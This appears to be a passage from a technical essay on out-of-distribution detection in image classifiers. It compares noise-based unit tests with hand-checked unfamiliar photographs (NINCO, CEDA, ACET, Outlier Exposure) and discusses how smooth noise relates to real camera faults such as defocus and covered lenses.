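$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\max_{k} \log p_k(z)\right]$$

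The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class $y_i$ of each training image $x_i$. The second is the average logarithm of the confidence on noise images $z$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With ten classes, the second term is −0.19 at a confidence of 0.825 and reaches its minimum of −2.30 when all classes are equally probable (author's calculation).

One could argue that a pass on smooth noise still counts after this training, because every test image is new and the network can't have memorised it. But the network may have learned a solution that works only for blurred noise, so you have to test it on other images. Hein and colleagues did this for their CIFAR-10 networks, with these results for MMC:

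| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Smooth noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on smooth noise greatly lowered confidence on house numbers but barely changed it on classrooms or CIFAR-100. House numbers often have plain backgrounds and soft edges, so they are probably the most similar to smooth noise (author's inference). Similarity also depends on the classifier. When the network was trained to classify house numbers, CEDA cut its confidence on classrooms from 0.722 to 0.364.

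The same training lowers confidence on smooth noise to exactly the even share, with no change in test error on CIFAR-10. Evidently the network can easily distinguish smooth noise from photographs, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to lower its confidence on the noise. This finding is useful, but it makes a perfect score after CEDA unsurprising.

Training on one kind of noise doesn't necessarily help with another. Meinke and Hein tested an ordinary network and one trained with ACET on uniform noise, using both uniform and smooth noise as test inputs. They made the smooth noise from shuffled test photographs. The table gives AUROC.

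| Training data | Uniform noise: ordinary | Uniform noise: ACET | Smooth noise: ordinary | Smooth noise: ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.734 | 0.663 |

All three networks became perfect on the noise they trained on and somewhat worse on smooth noise. Retraining alone can move AUROC by a few hundredths, so the decline may be chance, but the results show no sign that training on raw noise helps with smooth noise. Testing only on uniform noise would have made it seem that ACET had solved the problem.

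Hendrycks and colleagues also had poor results with artificial outliers in their work on Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly across classes on unrelated images. When they made the outliers by distorting images with noise, the classifier memorised them without getting better at detecting new kinds of outlier, and real photographs worked better. In Meinke and Hein's tests, Outlier Exposure with tiny images raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs from 0.873 to 0.953 for a CIFAR-10 network. For a CIFAR-100 network, it raised AUROC on smooth noise from 0.734 to 0.869, although the training set contained no smooth noise.

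A noise test is most informative when the network has never trained on images generated in the same or a similar way. If the network has trained on smoothed noise, blobs are a better test than new samples of smoothed noise. Anyone reporting a pass should state which artificial images the training included.

### Noise tests and unfamiliar photographs

NINCO contains both 5,879 hand-checked photographs in 64 OOD classes and the 17 unit tests, so the same detectors can be compared on both. Bitterwolf and colleagues combined 26 ImageNet classifiers with a range of OOD scores. For 25 of the 26, the score that did best on photographs uses the network's features directly. Yet three of the leading feature-based scores, ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance, each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. The relative version takes an image's distance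 to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training set as a whole.

Individual detectors show how loose the connection is. The last column gives the average percentage of photographs wrongly accepted across the 64 classes.

| Network | Score | Unit tests failed, of 17 | Photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Mahalanobis | 0 | 27.5 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Nearest neighbours | 0 | 62.7 |
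| CLIP, used with captions only | Softmax over captions | 0 | 67.1 |
| ViT-B, pretrained with CLIP and ImageNet-12k | Softmax confidence | 0 | 50.2 |
| ViT-B, pretrained with CLIP and ImageNet-12k | Mahalanobis | 16 | 52.6 |

Four of these detectors pass every unit test, but their error rates on photographs range from 27.5% to 67.1%. The last two rows use the same network. Changing the score from softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis distance raises the number of failed tests from none to 16 but hardly changes the error rate on photographs.

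Photographs and noise are difficult for different reasons. The hardest photographs show something very similar to a training class. The best detector in the table accepts 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confuses with sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confuses with bagels. To reject them, a detector has to be sensitive to small differences between related things. Noise doesn't resemble any training class, and detectors usually fail on it because their scores behave unexpectedly on images unlike any photograph. For example, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance can accept nearly empty images because these images produce small features.

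A detector can do well on both photographs and unit tests. Of all the detectors tested, the first in the table is the best on photographs, and it also passes all 17 unit tests. Scores that compare the direction of the features with each class average, ignoring their length, did well too. One such cosine score failed several unit tests on only 7 of the 26 classifiers and usually beat softmax confidence on photographs. Ignoring the length probably helps with noise for the same reason as in *Mahalanobis++* (author's inference).

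The table shows that a pass on noise does not imply good results on photographs, though it covers only classifiers published by 2023, and the proportions may be different for newer ones. Noise tests are better for finding specific faults in a score.

### What benchmarks include

Bitterwolf and colleagues keep the unit tests out of NINCO's main score because the artificial images aren't a varied sample of what a detector might encounter. An average would also hide a complete failure on one test. If a detector accepts 27.5% of the images in a typical class, adding a test in which it accepts every black image raises its average over 65 classes to only 28.6% (author's calculation). Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed tests next to the result on photographs.

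OpenOOD v1.5, a widely used set of OOD benchmarks from 2023, includes the NINCO photographs but not smooth noise. All five of its standard OOD sets for ImageNet classifiers consist of photographs. A detector could therefore rank high on it and still accept every smooth noise image, so a developer who wants to know about noise has to run the unit tests separately.

### Camera faults

Bitterwolf and colleagues justify some of their unit tests by citing camera malfunction and occlusion. They are most concerned about plain black, white and grey images, which many of the detectors accept. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM both fail as completely on plain black and plain white images as on grey ones. Camera malfunction and occlusion are plausible reasons for the tests, but the paper doesn't report how often cameras in use produce such images or what images a classifier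 receives when a real fault occurs.

Smooth noise most resembles a badly out-of-focus photograph. A defocused lens spreads each point of light over a disc, and a disc $b$ pixels wide blurs about as much as a Gaussian filter with a σ of $b/4$. Hein and colleagues used filters with a σ of 1.0 to 2.5 pixels on 32-pixel images, which corresponds to discs 13% to 31% as wide as the image. A 50 mm lens at f/2 on a full-frame camera, focused on the far distance, blurs an object this much when it is 11 to 28 cm away. For a small camera with a 6 mm lens at f/2 and a sensor 9 mm wide, the distance is 6 to 16 mm (author's calculation). Smooth noise is therefore more like a photograph of a finger, a raindrop or a leaf almost touching the lens than one taken with a slightly wrong focus setting.

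Real defocus differs from smooth noise in several ways (author's inference). The lens blurs the scene before the sensor adds its own noise, so the image has soft shapes under a fine grain. Smooth noise has no grain because the filter is applied after the noise is generated. Colours in a real scene also tend to vary together, so blurred, shuffled photographs are a better match than blurred uniform noise. Finally, a camera doesn't normally stretch the blurred image to full contrast.

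Other camera faults need different tests. A covered lens gives a nearly black image with faint sensor noise. Only a shuffled photograph of a dark scene would come close to this, because the black unit test has no noise and the Gaussian noise test is centred on mid-grey. A sensor readout fault can produce stripes, which the horizontal-stripe test roughly imitates. Striped images are also hard to reject. A softmax detector on a ConvNeXt without extra pretraining accepts 60.5% of them but only 0.8% of smooth noise. Blobs, with their pure colours on black, don't resemble any common camera fault.

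Even rare faults can matter if a system processes enough images. A camera that records ten frames per second produces 864,000 frames a day, so a fault that affects one frame in a million would appear about once every 28 hours (author's calculation). Many faults also last for more than one frame. For example, dirt can stay on a lens for weeks.

The best way to find out whether smooth noise can replace real camera faults in later tests is to create the faults on purpose. You could take a few hundred pictures with the lens covered, smeared, wet or focused at the wrong distance, and run the classifier on these and the artificial images. If it responds to the real faults much as it does to smooth noise at a particular σ and contrast, the noise can replace them. If it doesn't, the pictures with real faults are the better test for that camera.
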